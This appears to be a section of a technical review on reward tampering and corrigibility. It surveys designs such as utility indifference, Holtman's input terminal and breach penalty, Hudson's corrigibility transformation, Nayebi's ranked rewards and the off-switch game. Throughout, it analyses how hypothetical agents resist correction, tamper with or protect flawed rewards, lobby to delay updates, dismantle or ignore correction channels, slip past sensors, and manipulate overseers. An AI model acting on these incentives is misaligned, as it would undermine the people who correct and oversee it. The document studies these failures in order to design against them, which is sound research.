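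Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface. It discovers that a bug lets it submit a command instead of a move, and that one such command makes its utility function return 1 forever. What it does next depends on how it evaluates the future, and Everitt and colleagues distinguish three kinds of agent. A hedonistic agent scores each future step by the function it will hold at that step, so it issues the command. An ignorant agent scores the future by its present function, but assumes that it will carry on acting as it does now. It expects to keep playing good chess after the command, so it sees no difference between issuing it and not issuing it. A realistic agent also uses its present function, but predicts correctly that it would lose interest in chess. It doesn't issue the command. In the invented example, the three agents reach these values:

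| Agent | Function used to score the future | Expected behaviour after tampering | Value of tampering | Value of honest work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one held at each step | Stops working | 100 | 10 |
| Ignorant | The present one | Keeps working | 10 | 10 |
| Realistic | The present one | Stops working | 0 | 10 |

Everitt and colleagues conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent both anticipates the consequences and judges them by its present function. The ignorant agent has no motive either to tamper or to avoid tampering, so it may tamper by accident or for some trivial gain. The realistic agent needs no rule against self-modification. Everitt and colleagues count this as an advantage because some modifications are useful, such as one that speeds up the agent's computations without changing its behaviour, and it would be hard to write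 a penalty that spared only those.

The proof assumes that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. Everitt and Hutter later pointed out how this assumption could fail. If others can read an agent's reward function, the agent may change it to convince them that it will cooperate. An agent might also alter the function to see how its user reacts, if the reaction would reveal something useful about the world.

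### A simulated car factory

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) simulates a realistic agent in a world that contains its reward function, which can be changed. The agent runs a car factory and knows the physics of its world perfectly, so the simulation shows the best plan rather than what a learner would discover. It receives a reward of 2 for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. After the sixth step, people press a button to stop petrol production, and after that each petrol car lowers its reward by 2. A correction term in the reward removes the agent's motive to influence when people press the button.

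At the third step, Holtman let the agent change its own reward function without losing any production. One change set a new reward for electric cars before the button press. The agent was indifferent when the new value was 0.5 or 1.5, because petrol cars at 2 would still be the better product, but it never made the change when the value was 2 or more. Another change set a new reward for petrol cars after the button press. The agent was indifferent when the new value was 0.5, which left electric cars more profitable, and refused when it was 1 or more. The agent was therefore protecting its future behaviour rather than the exact content of its reward function.

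Holtman argues that the agent would also act against any outside process that was about to corrupt the function. He did not simulate this case directly, but he did simulate a process that would disable electric car production at the tenth step. The agent could stop the process at the third step by giving up one car. An agent without the correction term did so, but the agent with the term did not, because it planned as if nobody would ever press the button and it would never need to build electric cars. That agent stopped the process only after Holtman added a penalty of 10,000 for letting its ability to do well after the button press fall below a minimum.

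Holtman tested how much protection the agent's own motive provides by adding a creature called the Bribal Cat, which offered the agent free petrol cars in return for deleting the correction term. The agent refused four cars and accepted six. After Holtman added a penalty of 10,000 points for any change to the reward function, it took 5,006 cars to bribe the agent. Each car is worth 2 points, so the first 5,000 cancel the penalty and the other six are the original bribe. The penalty made the agent harder to bribe but also easier to threaten. Holtman notes that an attacker who demands two cars in return for not modifying the function will get them even if the threat isn't very credible. Two cars are worth 4 points and the penalty is 10,000, so the agent should hand them over if it thinks the chance of the attack is above about 0.04 per cent.

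### Applying the comparison to a learner

The agents described so far plan with a model of the world and of themselves. Most learners make no such plan, so there is nowhere to insert the present reward function. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) treats each new experience as a proposed modification of the learner. Before the learner trains on an experience, the method predicts how the training would change the learner's behaviour and evaluates the result by the learner's current values.

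The method adds a check to learners that store their experiences in a buffer and train on samples from it. Each experience records a state, an action, the reward and the next state. The learner uses these experiences to train a reward model R̂, which predicts the reward for an action, and a value function Q, which estimates the total return that follows an action. The method first compares each new experience's reward with R̂'s prediction. If they nearly agree, the experience goes into the buffer without further checks, which saves computation. Otherwise, the method makes two copies of the learner and trains both for the same number of updates, typically 5,000 in the gridworlds. One copy trains on the buffer with the new experience and the other on the buffer without it.

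Both copies then act in the environment, or in a model of it, for n steps from the same starting states. A frozen evaluator made from the original learner's current R̂ and Q scores each run as

R̂(s₀, a₀) + γR̂(s₁, a₁) + … + γⁿ⁻¹R̂(sₙ₋₁, aₙ₋₁) + γⁿQ(sₙ, aₙ).

The new experience enters the buffer only if the copy trained on it scores at least as high as the other copy. Otherwise, the method discards the experience and resets the environment. A new reward source cannot inflate its own evaluation, because R̂ and Q have not yet been trained on its rewards.

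Opryshko and colleagues prove three guarantees, assuming that the evaluator's estimate of each policy's return is within ε of the return under the intended reward. The method rejects any experience that would lower the intended return by more than 2ε, never rejects one that would raise it by more than 2ε, and loses at most 2ε by accepting one. The bound is 2ε because the evaluator may overrate one copy by ε and underrate the other by ε. The guarantees apply to each experience separately and do not by themselves limit the total loss over many.

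They are also only as good as ε. If R̂ is wrong by at most ε_R on any step, and Q by at most ε_Q, then, given exact knowledge of the environment and enough runs,

ε ≤ ε_R(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ) + γⁿε_Q.

With the usual gridworld settings, γ = 0.95 and n = 30, this comes to about 15.7ε_R + 0.21ε_Q. Gridworld rewards range from −1 to 1, so an error of 0.1 in the reward model could allow the return to fall by about 3.1. Opryshko and colleagues expect the real margin to be smaller, because the same evaluator judges both copies and many of its errors should cancel out.

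They tested the method on seven tasks with a built-in exploit. Four were gridworlds:

- In Box Moving, the agent should push a box upwards, but a tile at the bottom pays a spurious 5 points.
- In Absent Supervisor, a shortcut carries a punishment only when a supervisor is present, which is half the time.
- In Tomato Watering, a bucket makes every cell look like a watered tomato.
- In their version of Rocks and Diamonds, a switch makes each rock pay 10 points.

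The other three were simulated robots. An arm called Reacher could earn 50 points by holding its tip in a small hidden region for 15 frames. Simulated sensor failures gave bonuses to the four-legged Ant when it hit the ground hard at speed, and to the two-legged HalfCheetah when it ran with its front too low.

Opryshko and colleagues ran each experiment with 10 random seeds. They compared learners using the method to the same learners without it, an "Oracle" trained on the intended reward, and a policy that stopped learning after pretraining. The learners without the method exploited the flaws. With the method, final performance was comparable to the Oracle's on all seven tasks, although the HalfCheetah average was slightly lower. The policy that stopped learning did much worse than the Oracle on the robot tasks, so the method did not avoid the exploits simply by preventing improvement.

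Opryshko and colleagues also removed the two-branch test, froze the reward model after pretraining and trained the learner on the frozen model's predictions. The learner matched the Oracle on five of the seven tasks. Freezing the reward model is a cruder way of judging by the present reward, so the result supports that general idea, but it also shows that most of these tasks did not need the test's forecasts. The clearest exception was Absent Supervisor, where nine of the ten seeds without the test did worse than the worst Oracle seed. In one Ant run, the learner exploited errors in the frozen model until its predicted return far exceeded any real return it could have achieved.

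Another variant, directly relevant to upkeep incentives, kept rejected experiences with a large negative reward attached instead of discarding them. This worked less well because, as punished experiences built up in the buffer, they taught the forecast copies as well as the learner to avoid the exploit. The copies then no longer learned the exploit, so the method could not detect when a new experience led towards it. Comparing policies before and after a single training update also failed, because the reward model and value function already favoured the exploit by the time the policy changed.

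This protection depends on the learner having some experience without exploits before it meets one. In Box Moving, the method did no better than the unprotected learner when it had no such pretraining, but 300 steps of pretraining were enough for every seed to avoid the exploit. For the gridworlds, Opryshko and colleagues built safe versions of each task with the exploit removed, which requires the designer to know what to remove. For the robots, data from random movements was enough, because these exploits were hard to find by chance. Performance also became less reliable as the full task differed more from the safe one. For example, detection was less consistent when the number of supervisors was raised from one to ten, a purely visual change.

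The forecasts made training take 1.8 times as long for Reacher (135 minutes instead of 75), 3 times as long for Ant and 4.2 times as long for HalfCheetah. Most tests ran the two copies in the true environment. A learned model of the environment worked in Box Moving, the only task where one was tried. No experiment involved a language model. Training two copies of one over thousands of updates to check a single experience would take far more compute.

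### Easy and hard wireheading

In *Stable Pointers to Value II*, Demski calls the problem that current-reward optimisation solves the "easy problem of wireheading". The hard problem arises when the designers can't give the agent a function to judge outcomes by. If the goal is to satisfy a person, that person's future opinion is part of the world, and the agent can make it more favourable by manipulating them. Of the attacks described earlier, the easy problem roughly corresponds to tampering with the reward function and the hard problem to tampering with the feedback.

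Hibbard later took up a version of the hard problem in *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption* (2015), which considers an agent whose model of the world includes people. Simulated versions of these people look at a course of events and assign it a value. If the agent always uses people as they were just before its latest action, it keeps up with their changing values, but it can also gain by making them easier to please. The designers could instead have it judge all events by people as they were at one fixed moment, which part of its program moves forward from time to time. This removes the gain, but the agent's plans assume that the moment stays fixed, so they conflict with the part of the program that moves it, and the agent might delete that part.

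Hibbard chose the first option and added a check. For each past action, the agent compares how people valued a course of events before the action with how people after the action would value the same events. If the second value is higher, the action has changed the people and not just their circumstances, so it counts as worth 0. For example, if people would have rated a week's events at 0.6 before the agent influenced them and rate the same week at 0.9 afterwards, the action gets no credit. In the strictest version, a rise at any later time cancels the credit, while looser versions use the average or the trend. The check would also penalise harmless influence, such as teaching someone to enjoy chess, because that person would then value a week of chess more highly than before. Hibbard admits that it is hard to imagine a proof that the agent would avoid manipulation in future, because the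 agent has to generalise from past actions. He suggests estimating the probability instead.

Corrupted inputs are a separate problem. If the agent applies its present reward function to predicted camera images, it will give full reward to a plan to put a picture in front of the camera. Hibbard proposes defining the function over a model of the world instead, but this helps only if the function interprets the model correctly. In an example from Everitt and Hutter, a model represents 90 per cent confidence in one state over another as (0.9, 0.1). After retraining, it might represent the same belief as (0.1, 0.9), and an unchanged reward function would then reward the opposite behaviour. An agent that foresees this has a reason to preserve its model of the world as well as its reward function. The method tested by Opryshko and colleagues also depended on an accurate model, and in Tomato Watering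 it worked only when they gave the evaluator a model that tracked the real tomatoes.

### Protecting a mistaken function

The agent's calculation does not refer to the intended reward. Suppose the present function mistakenly gives 5 per step for going in circles and 1 for useful work. By that function, circling forever is worth 50. If someone corrected the function, the agent would switch to useful work, which the old function values at only 10. The agent therefore has the same kind of reason to avoid correction as to avoid corruption, and no reason to look for the mistake or report it. Everitt and Hutter illustrate this with a version of the rocks-and-diamonds grid in which the initial function wrongly rewards rocks and visiting the user would correct it. The optimal realistic agent walks around the user and collects rocks.

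The method of Opryshko and colleagues has the same weakness. They acknowledge that a poor initial evaluator can entrench bad preferences, and that their method would not have stopped the boat that circled for points if the reward model had already learned to reward those points. If the designers then corrected the rewards, the two-branch test could reject the corrected experiences, because a learner trained on them would collect fewer of the points that the old evaluator rewards.

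## Protecting the reward system without shutting people out

An agent that guards its current reward function has the same kind of reason to block an engineer who corrects the function as it has to block an intruder who corrupts it. The agent's calculation doesn't account for whether an edit brings the implemented reward closer to the intended one, which is the difference between the two.

A designer who wants the agent to stop intruders but let engineers change the reward system has to distinguish legitimate edits by something the agent can recognise, such as the terminal they come through. The agent should not block these edits or try to cause them, and ideally it should keep the terminal working.

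### The conditions for corrigibility

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, set four conditions for a corrigible agent:

1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures that break, or at least tells the programmers about the breakage.
4. It preserves their ability to correct it or shut it down, even when it modifies itself or builds other agents.

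The third condition is the closest to an upkeep incentive, but it has received the least attention. One reason may be that Soares and colleagues then studied a simpler problem, an agent with a shutdown button, and listed five separate requirements for it. The agent must shut down when someone presses the button, have no incentive to prevent a press, have no incentive to cause one, build only agents that also obey the button, and otherwise pursue its ordinary goal. Later researchers have often used this list as the definition of corrigibility, and it doesn't mention repair. Holtman constructed agents that provably meet all five requirements and a sixth of his own, then described a case in which such an agent is still less corrigible than its designers would like.

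Soares and colleagues would rather build an agent that has no motive to deceive people or block the button than penalise it for doing so. They argue that a penalised agent keeps its motive to resist and gains a reason to search for kinds of deception that the penalty doesn't cover. They compare the penalty to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil.

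### Compensating the agent for a correction

A fixed reward for shutting down doesn't work. Suppose continued work is worth 10 to the agent, shutting down is worth 4, and there is a one-half probability that people will press the shutdown button. The agent expects 7, so it would give up anything less than 3 to make sure nobody presses the button. If shutting down were worth 15, the agent would want the button pressed, and if it couldn't reach the button itself, it might deliberately cause harm to get people to press it. A reward of exactly 10 would leave it neutral, but only until the value of continued work changed.

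Utility indifference, a technique due to Stuart Armstrong, adjusts the reward as those prospects change. Let U_N be the agent's ordinary utility and U_S a utility that favours shutting down. If nobody presses the button after the agent's action *a*, the agent receives U_N. If somebody does, it receives U_S + f(a), where

f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a].

The first term gives the agent the value it would have expected without a press, and the second cancels the value it expects from shutting down. The total expected value is E[U_N | no press, a] with or without a press, so the agent won't give up any expected value to change the chance of a press. The same method works for other corrections if U_S is a new reward function instead of a utility for shutting down.

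According to *Utility indifference*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, one aim of this research was to design an agent that wants to preserve the switch. Soares and colleagues proved that their version of the technique has the opposite effect. In their example, an agent on a building site writes the software for the heavy machinery. Suppose the project is worth 10, and making the machines stop when someone presses the button would reduce that value by 0.1. Suppose also that U_S is 0 if the machines stop and −1,000 if they carry on.

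| Software | Value if nobody presses | U_S if somebody presses | Compensation | Total if somebody presses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines obey the button | 9.9 | 0 | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| Machines ignore the button | 10 | −1,000 | 1,010 | 10 |

The agent leaves out the stop function because the compensation grows to cover any damage from the omission. For the same reason, it would not give up 0.1 to repair a broken button. Soares and colleagues consider this problem hard to fix because it follows directly from the balancing.

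They illustrate a second problem with a coin toss. The agent gets 10 for heads and 0 for tails, so it expects 5 if it just watches. It could instead build a small arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so E[U_N | no press] rises to 10 and the agent builds the arm. It would also dismantle a mechanism that pressed the button after heads. In a more serious case, an agent that can't reach the button might commit itself to destructive behaviour whenever things go badly, so that people shut it down.

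Soares and colleagues suggest that the agent might solve this second problem by considering what would have happened if nobody had pressed the button, instead of only the cases in which nobody presses it.

### An input terminal with a penalty for breaches

*AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* describes a design that works in roughly this way. Holtman splits the reward function into two layers. The outer layer never changes, and the agent's drive to preserve its goals applies to this layer. It reads its current instructions from an inner reward function, which authorised people can replace through an input terminal. At the step when a new function arrives, the agent also receives a one-time payment of

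V_old(s) − V_new(s),

where V_old(s) is the most it could expect from its present state *s* if the old function stayed in force forever, and V_new(s) is the same for the new function. If these are 100 and 60, the payment is 40, and the agent loses nothing by the change. Because the payment depends on the state in which the update arrives, building the arm in the coin example would no longer help. After tails the old function offers 0, so a press at that point brings only 0.

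Holtman tested the design in a car factory like the one in his earlier simulation, but here people turn the agent against petrol cars by uploading a new function instead of pressing a button. The agent can delay the upload by building nine cars per step instead of ten and using the remaining resources to lobby. Without the compensating payment, the agent lobbied whenever lobbying had any effect, and when lobbying was effective enough, the upload never happened. With the payment, the agent didn't lobby.

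In a second simulation, the agent sometimes lobbied to delay the upload. If petrol cars kept coming after the upload, people would conclude that the terminal was faulty and, normally three steps later, disable the machinery that made them. This never happened in the actual run, because the agent always obeyed the new function, but it did happen in the imagined future used to calculate V_old, where the agent carried on making petrol cars. Delaying the real upload also delayed the imagined loss of the machinery, which increased the agent's compensation. The agent lobbied when each act of lobbying delayed the upload by between 0.4 and 0.8 of a step. At higher values it stopped, which Holtman finds encouraging.

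The agent also plans as if its instructions will never change, which Holtman calls bureaucratic blindness. In one run, just before the upload, it stopped production to build extra petrol-car machinery that it never used. It also neglected machinery that only a future instruction would require. As in his earlier paper, a large penalty for losing the ability to carry out such an instruction made the agent maintain this machinery. The newer paper extends the penalty to a collection of possible future instructions, and people can adjust it through the terminal because it is part of the inner function.

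Holtman proved that, under certain conditions, the agent is indifferent to who or what controls the signal from the terminal. This makes it accept corrections, but also gives it no reason to keep an impostor away from the terminal, so the designers have to do that with access controls. The proof also doesn't cover the terminal as a physical object, which the agent might take apart for spare parts.

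To protect the computer that runs the agent, Holtman proposes a breach penalty. The computer stands in its own building, with sensors watching five metres of mostly empty space around it. Anything new that enters this space triggers the penalty, so the charge comes before the intruder reaches the machine. To set its size, the designers first cap the reward from the car counter at C, twice the production rate they expect over the next few months. Suppose that they expect a reward of 10 per step and γ is 0.9. The cap is then 20 per step, and the most that a faked counter could ever yield is

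20 / (1 − 0.9) = 200.

A penalty of 200 cancels all of it, while honest production is worth 100. If other sensors also contribute to the reward, the designers cap those too and increase the penalty to match. Without the cap, the penalty would have to be huge, which Holtman thinks would make a capable agent neglect its work to guard the computer.

The main objection is that the penalty deters only an agent that expects to trigger it. Holtman imagines an agent that paints pink polka dots on a robot and sends it into the building. The agent's training records contain nothing similar, and it wrongly predicts that the sensors will almost certainly miss the robot. To partly address the risk of undetected breaches, he proposes putting the same sensors around a decoy button inside the factory. Pressing this button without triggering the sensors shuts the agent down and earns it a higher reward than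 breaching the real zone. An agent that finds a way past the sensors would then try it on the decoy first, revealing the flaw. The decoy works only if the agent believes its method will succeed there too, and it doesn't help with an attack that the agent never recognises as a breach.

### Letting the agent refuse updates

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) describes a three-step method for turning almost any goal into one that accepts updates, without balancing the value of the old goal against that of the new one.

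First, every action includes an additional choice, to accept or reject any update that arrives through the proper channel while the agent carries out the action. Rejection costs nothing. Secondly, the agent estimates Q(s, a, reject), the total reward that the original goal can expect if the agent takes action *a* in state *s*, rejects any update during that step, and then continues to pursue the original goal. Thirdly, the agent's actual reward for the action is

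Q(s, a, reject) + δ if it accepts updates, or Q(s, a, reject) if it rejects them,

where δ is a small positive number. The agent is myopic, meaning that it maximises only this immediate reward, but Q already includes the long-term consequences.

Suppose work is worth 10, the agent can unplug the update channel for a penalty of 1, and people are about to send an update that would reduce the value of work to 0. Let δ be 0.5.

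| Action | Value under the original goal | Reward after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Work, reject updates | 10 | 10 |
| Work, accept updates | 0 | 10.5 |
| Unplug, reject updates | 9 | 9 |
| Unplug, accept updates | 9 | 9.5 |

Under the original goal, the agent rejects the update. After the transformation, it keeps working and accepts the update. Unplugging the channel is wasteful in either case, because the agent could reject the update without giving anything up. The bonus δ can be very small, since it only has to break the tie between accepting and rejecting. The agent receives the bonus for being willing to accept an update, whether or not one arrives, so it gains nothing by provoking one.

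Hudson's main theorem has two parts. The first is that the transformed goal is corrigible, meaning that the agent's best actions would be the same if updates sent through the proper channel could not change its goal. The second is that, until the first update signal, an agent with the transformed goal does as well by the original standard as one with the original goal. The first part assumes that the original goal assigns no value to preventing updates for its own sake. The second also assumes that the environment responds to the agent's actions, not its goal, except when an update changes the goal.

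The timing of the reward also removes a motive for tampering. The agent receives the reward after it chooses an action but before the action takes effect, so any change the action makes to the agent's goal or beliefs comes too late to increase the reward. Hudson lets the agent also reject updates on behalf of agents it builds. He adds a penalty for building an incorrigible agent, which has to exceed anything the agent could gain from building one. The designers would need to know which actions create incorrigible agents, and Hudson acknowledges that this part of the model is stylised.

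He tested the transformation in two gridworlds. In the first, the agent earned 32 for reaching a goal but had to cross two tiles, each with a 90 per cent chance of sending a shutdown signal. One tile's signal was proper and the other's improper, and each tile had a button that disabled it. The agent was supposed to disable only the improper tile. When the improper tile was already off, the transformed agent accepted shutdown in 92 per cent of 64 training runs, close to the 90 per cent rate at which signals occurred. The standard agent accepted in 8 per cent. An agent that could not reject signals resisted shutdown another way, by pressing the button to disable the proper tile in 80 per cent of runs.

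In the second gridworld, the agent collected fruit, and picking supervised unripe fruit usually triggered an update that would make it leave unripe fruit alone. Where fruit was scarce, the transformed agent accepted an update about 95 per cent of the time and the standard agent about 5 per cent. An agent that received a large reward for being updated did so 74 per cent of the time. It often ignored a ripe fruit next to it to look for a supervised one, as one would expect when updates are rewarded.

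The first experiment also included an agent that received 128 for accepting a proper shutdown, four times the reward for reaching the goal. It accepted in only 9 per cent of runs, so it had evidently not learned its best policy. The comparison therefore shows that agents learn the transformed goal quickly, but not that the other incentives would fail after longer training. Hudson describes the results as preliminary, and neither experiment involved a language model.

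The transformed agent does guard its reward function against improper edits, because it can't reject them without losing reward and they would reduce Q. But it has no reason to care about the proper channel. In the example, an agent that could get 11 instead of 10 by dismantling the update terminal for parts would do so, since it would get 11.5 after the transformation. If the channel were broken and repairing it reduced the reward by 1, the agent would get 9.5 for repairing it and 10.5 for ignoring it. It would also accept a forged update sent through the proper channel. Hudson notes that the method doesn't strictly discourage actions that block updates without losing reward, and he proposes building the channel so that disrupting it would lose the agent a lot of reward. Designers could also include the condition of the channel in the original goal, but they would then have to decide how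 much weight to give it.

### Ranking separate rewards

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, starts with an impossibility result. Consider environments in which an agent can shut itself down for a reward of 0, can rewire its reward to a constant more than twice the highest ordinary reward, and can cause catastrophes to which its reward function wrongly gives a positive score. Nayebi argues that no single reward, maximised in the usual way, satisfies all five shutdown requirements in every such environment. His alternative is to score five things separately, in order of priority:

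1. *Deference.* The agent gets +1 if it proposes an action and waits for approval, and −1 if it acts without approval or shuts itself down.
2. *Access to the off switch.* The agent loses score in proportion to any change in the probability that the switch works.
3. *Truthfulness.* The agent gets +1 if everything it says is true, and −1 otherwise.
4. *Low impact.* The agent loses score for changing how well the situation serves a range of other goals.
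5. *The task.* This score has to stay between −B and B.

The agent maximises a weighted sum of the five scores, with weights chosen so that no gain on lower-ranked scores can make up for disobedience. Suppose the limit B on the task reward is 10, and deference, truthfulness, impact and the task have weights of 100, 60, 50 and 1. Acting without approval changes the deference score from +1 to −1, which lowers the sum by 200. The most the agent could gain from truthfulness, impact and the task together is 120 + 50 + 20 = 190. The ranking depends on B, because without a limit, a tampered task reward could outweigh all the higher-ranked scores.

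Nayebi proved that in a one-round game, the best policy always waits for approval, tells the truth and leaves the off switch as it is. The assistant in this game can act, wait or shut itself down, but it cannot rewire its reward. To prevent rewiring, Nayebi would hard-wire the five scores, which again means locking the reward system away.

The second score seems designed to protect the channel, but its formula uses the absolute size of the change in the probability that the switch works. Repairing a broken switch raises that probability from 0 to 1, so the agent loses as much as it would by breaking a working one. The 2025 version compares the probabilities before and after the agent's move, which at least gives the agent a reason to prevent a failure. In a version published in 2026, Nayebi compares the result with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, so the agent loses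 points for preventing a failure but not for allowing it. The truthfulness score doesn't give the agent a reason to report the fault either, since an agent that stays silent hasn't lied.

A designer could fix this by rewarding increases in the probability as much as the formula penalises decreases, though Nayebi doesn't suggest it. Repairing a broken switch would then earn the full weight of the second score. The agent couldn't gain by breaking the switch and repairing it one step later. It would lose a little, because γ discounts the later reward for the repair.

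Nayebi extends the guarantee to several rounds and to imperfectly learned scores, but the conditions he gave in 2025 make it very weak. Each safety margin has to exceed 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where M is the sum of the four safety weights plus B times the weight of the task. The margin for low impact can't exceed that score's own weight, which is the smallest of the four, so M is more than four times that weight. This requires 8γ/(1 − γ) < 1, so γ must be below 1/9, whereas Hudson's gridworlds used 0.95. The limit on the probability of failure also grows by a factor of at least 1/γ with each additional round. With γ = 0.1, it is 11,111 times as large for five rounds as for one.

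Even in a single round, someone still has to compute the five scores. For language models, Nayebi suggests using existing tests of factual accuracy for truthfulness and an ordinary human-feedback reward for the task. A model could learn to exploit any of these graders, and a flaw in a highly ranked one would outweigh good work on the task. Nayebi accepts that his design makes the risk of reward hacking depend on the quality of these evaluations. He argues that this is an ordinary machine-learning problem, which developers can work on with better data and testing, and that his design at least avoids hiding an incentive to disobey inside a single combined reward.

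### What a repair is worth

The table compares how each design treats an edit made through the proper channel.

| Design | Does the agent resist edits? | Does it seek to cause them? | Does it repair a broken channel? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | Not in general, but it may disable a trigger that follows good news | Yes, after bad news | Not if repair costs anything |
| Holtman's input terminal | Rarely; it lobbied for delay in one simulation | No | Only if its current instructions reward this |
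| Corrigibility transformation | Not if blocking them has a cost | No | Only if the original goal rewards this |
| Nayebi's ranked rewards | No, in the one-round game | No | No; repair lowers its score |

The last column follows from the first two. These designs stop the agent from fighting over corrections by making it neutral about them or by ranking deference above its task. Neither approach makes a working correction channel useful to the agent, so it won't give up any of its work to maintain one. Soares and colleagues raised this problem in 2015 when they asked how much time and effort an agent should spend on preserving its shutdown behaviour if it is otherwise meant to pursue its ordinary goal. Unlimited effort is not a good answer, because the agent would then spend valuable resources repeatedly checking that people could shut it down.

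A designer can reward an agent for each repair to the channel people use to correct its reward, but has to choose the size of the repair reward without knowing how serious a future fault will be. Rewarding repairs can also encourage the agent to break the channel so that it can fix it, unless breaking it carries a matching penalty. An agent would look after the channel without a repair reward if it expected people's corrections to help it do better by its own standards. The agent would have to be uncertain about what its reward should be and treat those corrections as evidence.

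## Giving the agent a reason to improve its feedback

An invented example shows how much reliable corrections can be worth to an agent that is unsure what the intended reward is. The agent is considering an action whose value under the intended reward is +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. If it acts at once, it expects

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4.

The agent could instead propose the action to an overseer who knows the true value and stops the action if it is harmful. The agent then gets 10 if the action is good and 0 if it is harmful, so it expects 8.

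Now let the overseer make the wrong decision 10 per cent of the time, whether the action is good or bad. Asking is then worth

0.8 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.2 × 0.1 × 20 = 6.8.

The agent loses 1.2 to the overseer's errors, so it would give up to 1.2 to remove them, for instance by running extra tests and showing the overseer the results. If the line to the overseer broke, the agent would have to act alone and would get 4, so repairing the line would be worth 2.8. The designer doesn't have to choose a reward for the repair. The agent also can't gain by breaking the line and then repairing it, because the repair only restores the working line it already had.

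If the overseer's error rate is *e*, asking is worth 8 − 12e. Once *e* exceeds one third, this is less than the 4 the agent expects from acting without asking, so it would not ask. For the agent, an improvement would then be worth making only if it brought the error rate below one third.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, studied this choice in a more general form. A robot wants to maximise a person's utility but is uncertain what that utility is. It can act immediately and bypass the person, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The robot's incentive to wait is

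Δ = E[π(U)U] − max(E[U], 0),

where U is the value of the action to the person and π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action of that value. The first term is the value of waiting, and the second is the value of the better alternative. With the perfect overseer in the invented example, Δ is 8 − 4 = 4.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the person always decides correctly, Δ is never negative, and it is positive when the robot believes the action could be either good or bad. If the person switches the robot off, the action would have been harmful, so the robot loses nothing by allowing the shutdown. The result parallels a theorem in decision theory that free information never lowers what a single decision maker can expect to achieve.

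The argument holds only if the person's decision is connected to the value of the action. In the invented example, if lightning struck the switch half the time, waiting would be worth only 2, and the robot would do better to disable the switch.

People are neither perfect nor random. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a person who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake:

π(U) = 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)).

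Here *e* is the base of natural logarithms, and a larger β means more mistakes. With β = 5, the person would wrongly stop the good action in the example about 12 per cent of the time, but would wrongly allow the bad one only about 2 per cent of the time. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to wait is

Δ = σ²E[π′(U)] − |μ|P(C).

The slope π′ measures how strongly the person's decision responds to the value of the action, and P(C) is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The robot therefore has the most reason to wait when it is very uncertain and the person's decisions closely follow the action's value, and the least when it is confident but the person often overrules it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car knows what it is supposed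 to do and the toddler doesn't, so it would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off switch.

### Assistance games

The off-switch game is a small example of an assistance game, in which a person and an assistant act in the same environment and share one reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ). The person's action is a_H, the assistant's is a_R, and θ stands for whatever determines the reward, such as the tests that code has to pass. Only the person knows θ. Fern and co-authors introduced such games in 2014 as "hidden-goal MDPs", and Hadfield-Menell and co-authors did so in 2016 as "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning".

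In RLHF, a model gets a higher reward when its answer fools the people rating it. In an assistance game, the reward depends on θ, which represents what people actually want, and not on their ratings. The agent therefore gains nothing from fooling people in itself, and asking them a question to learn more about θ may be worthwhile.

Until recently, researchers had solved these games only in tiny worlds with fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, set in a version of the video game Minecraft. The person wants to build a particular house, and the assistant can't see the plan. Both players get +1 for each correct placement or removal of a block and −1 for each incorrect one.

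PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm, learned to build almost nothing here. Laidlaw and colleagues attribute this to early training, when most of the assistant's building is wrong and loses reward. Their method extends AlphaZero, which combines a neural network with a search through possible future moves. It also predicts the person's actions and the reward, so the assistant learns to guess the goal separately from learning how to act. They tested the assistant with a simulated builder in 1,000 episodes, using houses it had not trained on.

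| Assistant | Share of house completed | Building actions by the simulated person | Share of house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Best PPO version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

AssistanceZero did equally well when Laidlaw and colleagues turned off the search after training, so the finished assistant did not need to plan ahead explicitly. It also reduced the number of actions that real people needed to take, and they rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human assistant. In one case it built the walls too high, but when the person removed a single block, it inferred the right height and removed the other extra blocks.

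This is good evidence that a trained system can treat a correction as information about a goal it can't see. It doesn't show that such a system would protect the means of correction, because the assistant could only move around and place or break blocks. Training also required a simulated person and a complete plan of every practice house, from which a program calculated the reward. Designers would find these much harder to supply for open-ended work, where nobody can write down the intended reward.

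### When approval defines the reward

The agent's incentive to improve feedback depends on how the agent interprets it. Suppose that in the invented example, the overseer's approval now defines an action's value instead of providing evidence about it. Every approved action is then worth 10, whatever its effects. Suppose also that the agent can manipulate the overseer into approving everything.

| What approval means to the agent | Value of asking a perfect overseer honestly | Value of manipulating the overseer |
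|---|---|---|
| Evidence of the action's value | 8 | 4 |
| The action's value itself | 8 | 10 |

If an agent treats approval as evidence of value, manipulating the overseer makes the approval worthless, because the agent learns nothing from an approval it would have received anyway. Its expected value is then 4, the same as if it acted alone. Manipulation is the best policy for an agent that treats approval as the definition of value, and its ideal overseer never objects. Both agents value honest asking at 8, so a test in which manipulation is impossible would not distinguish them.

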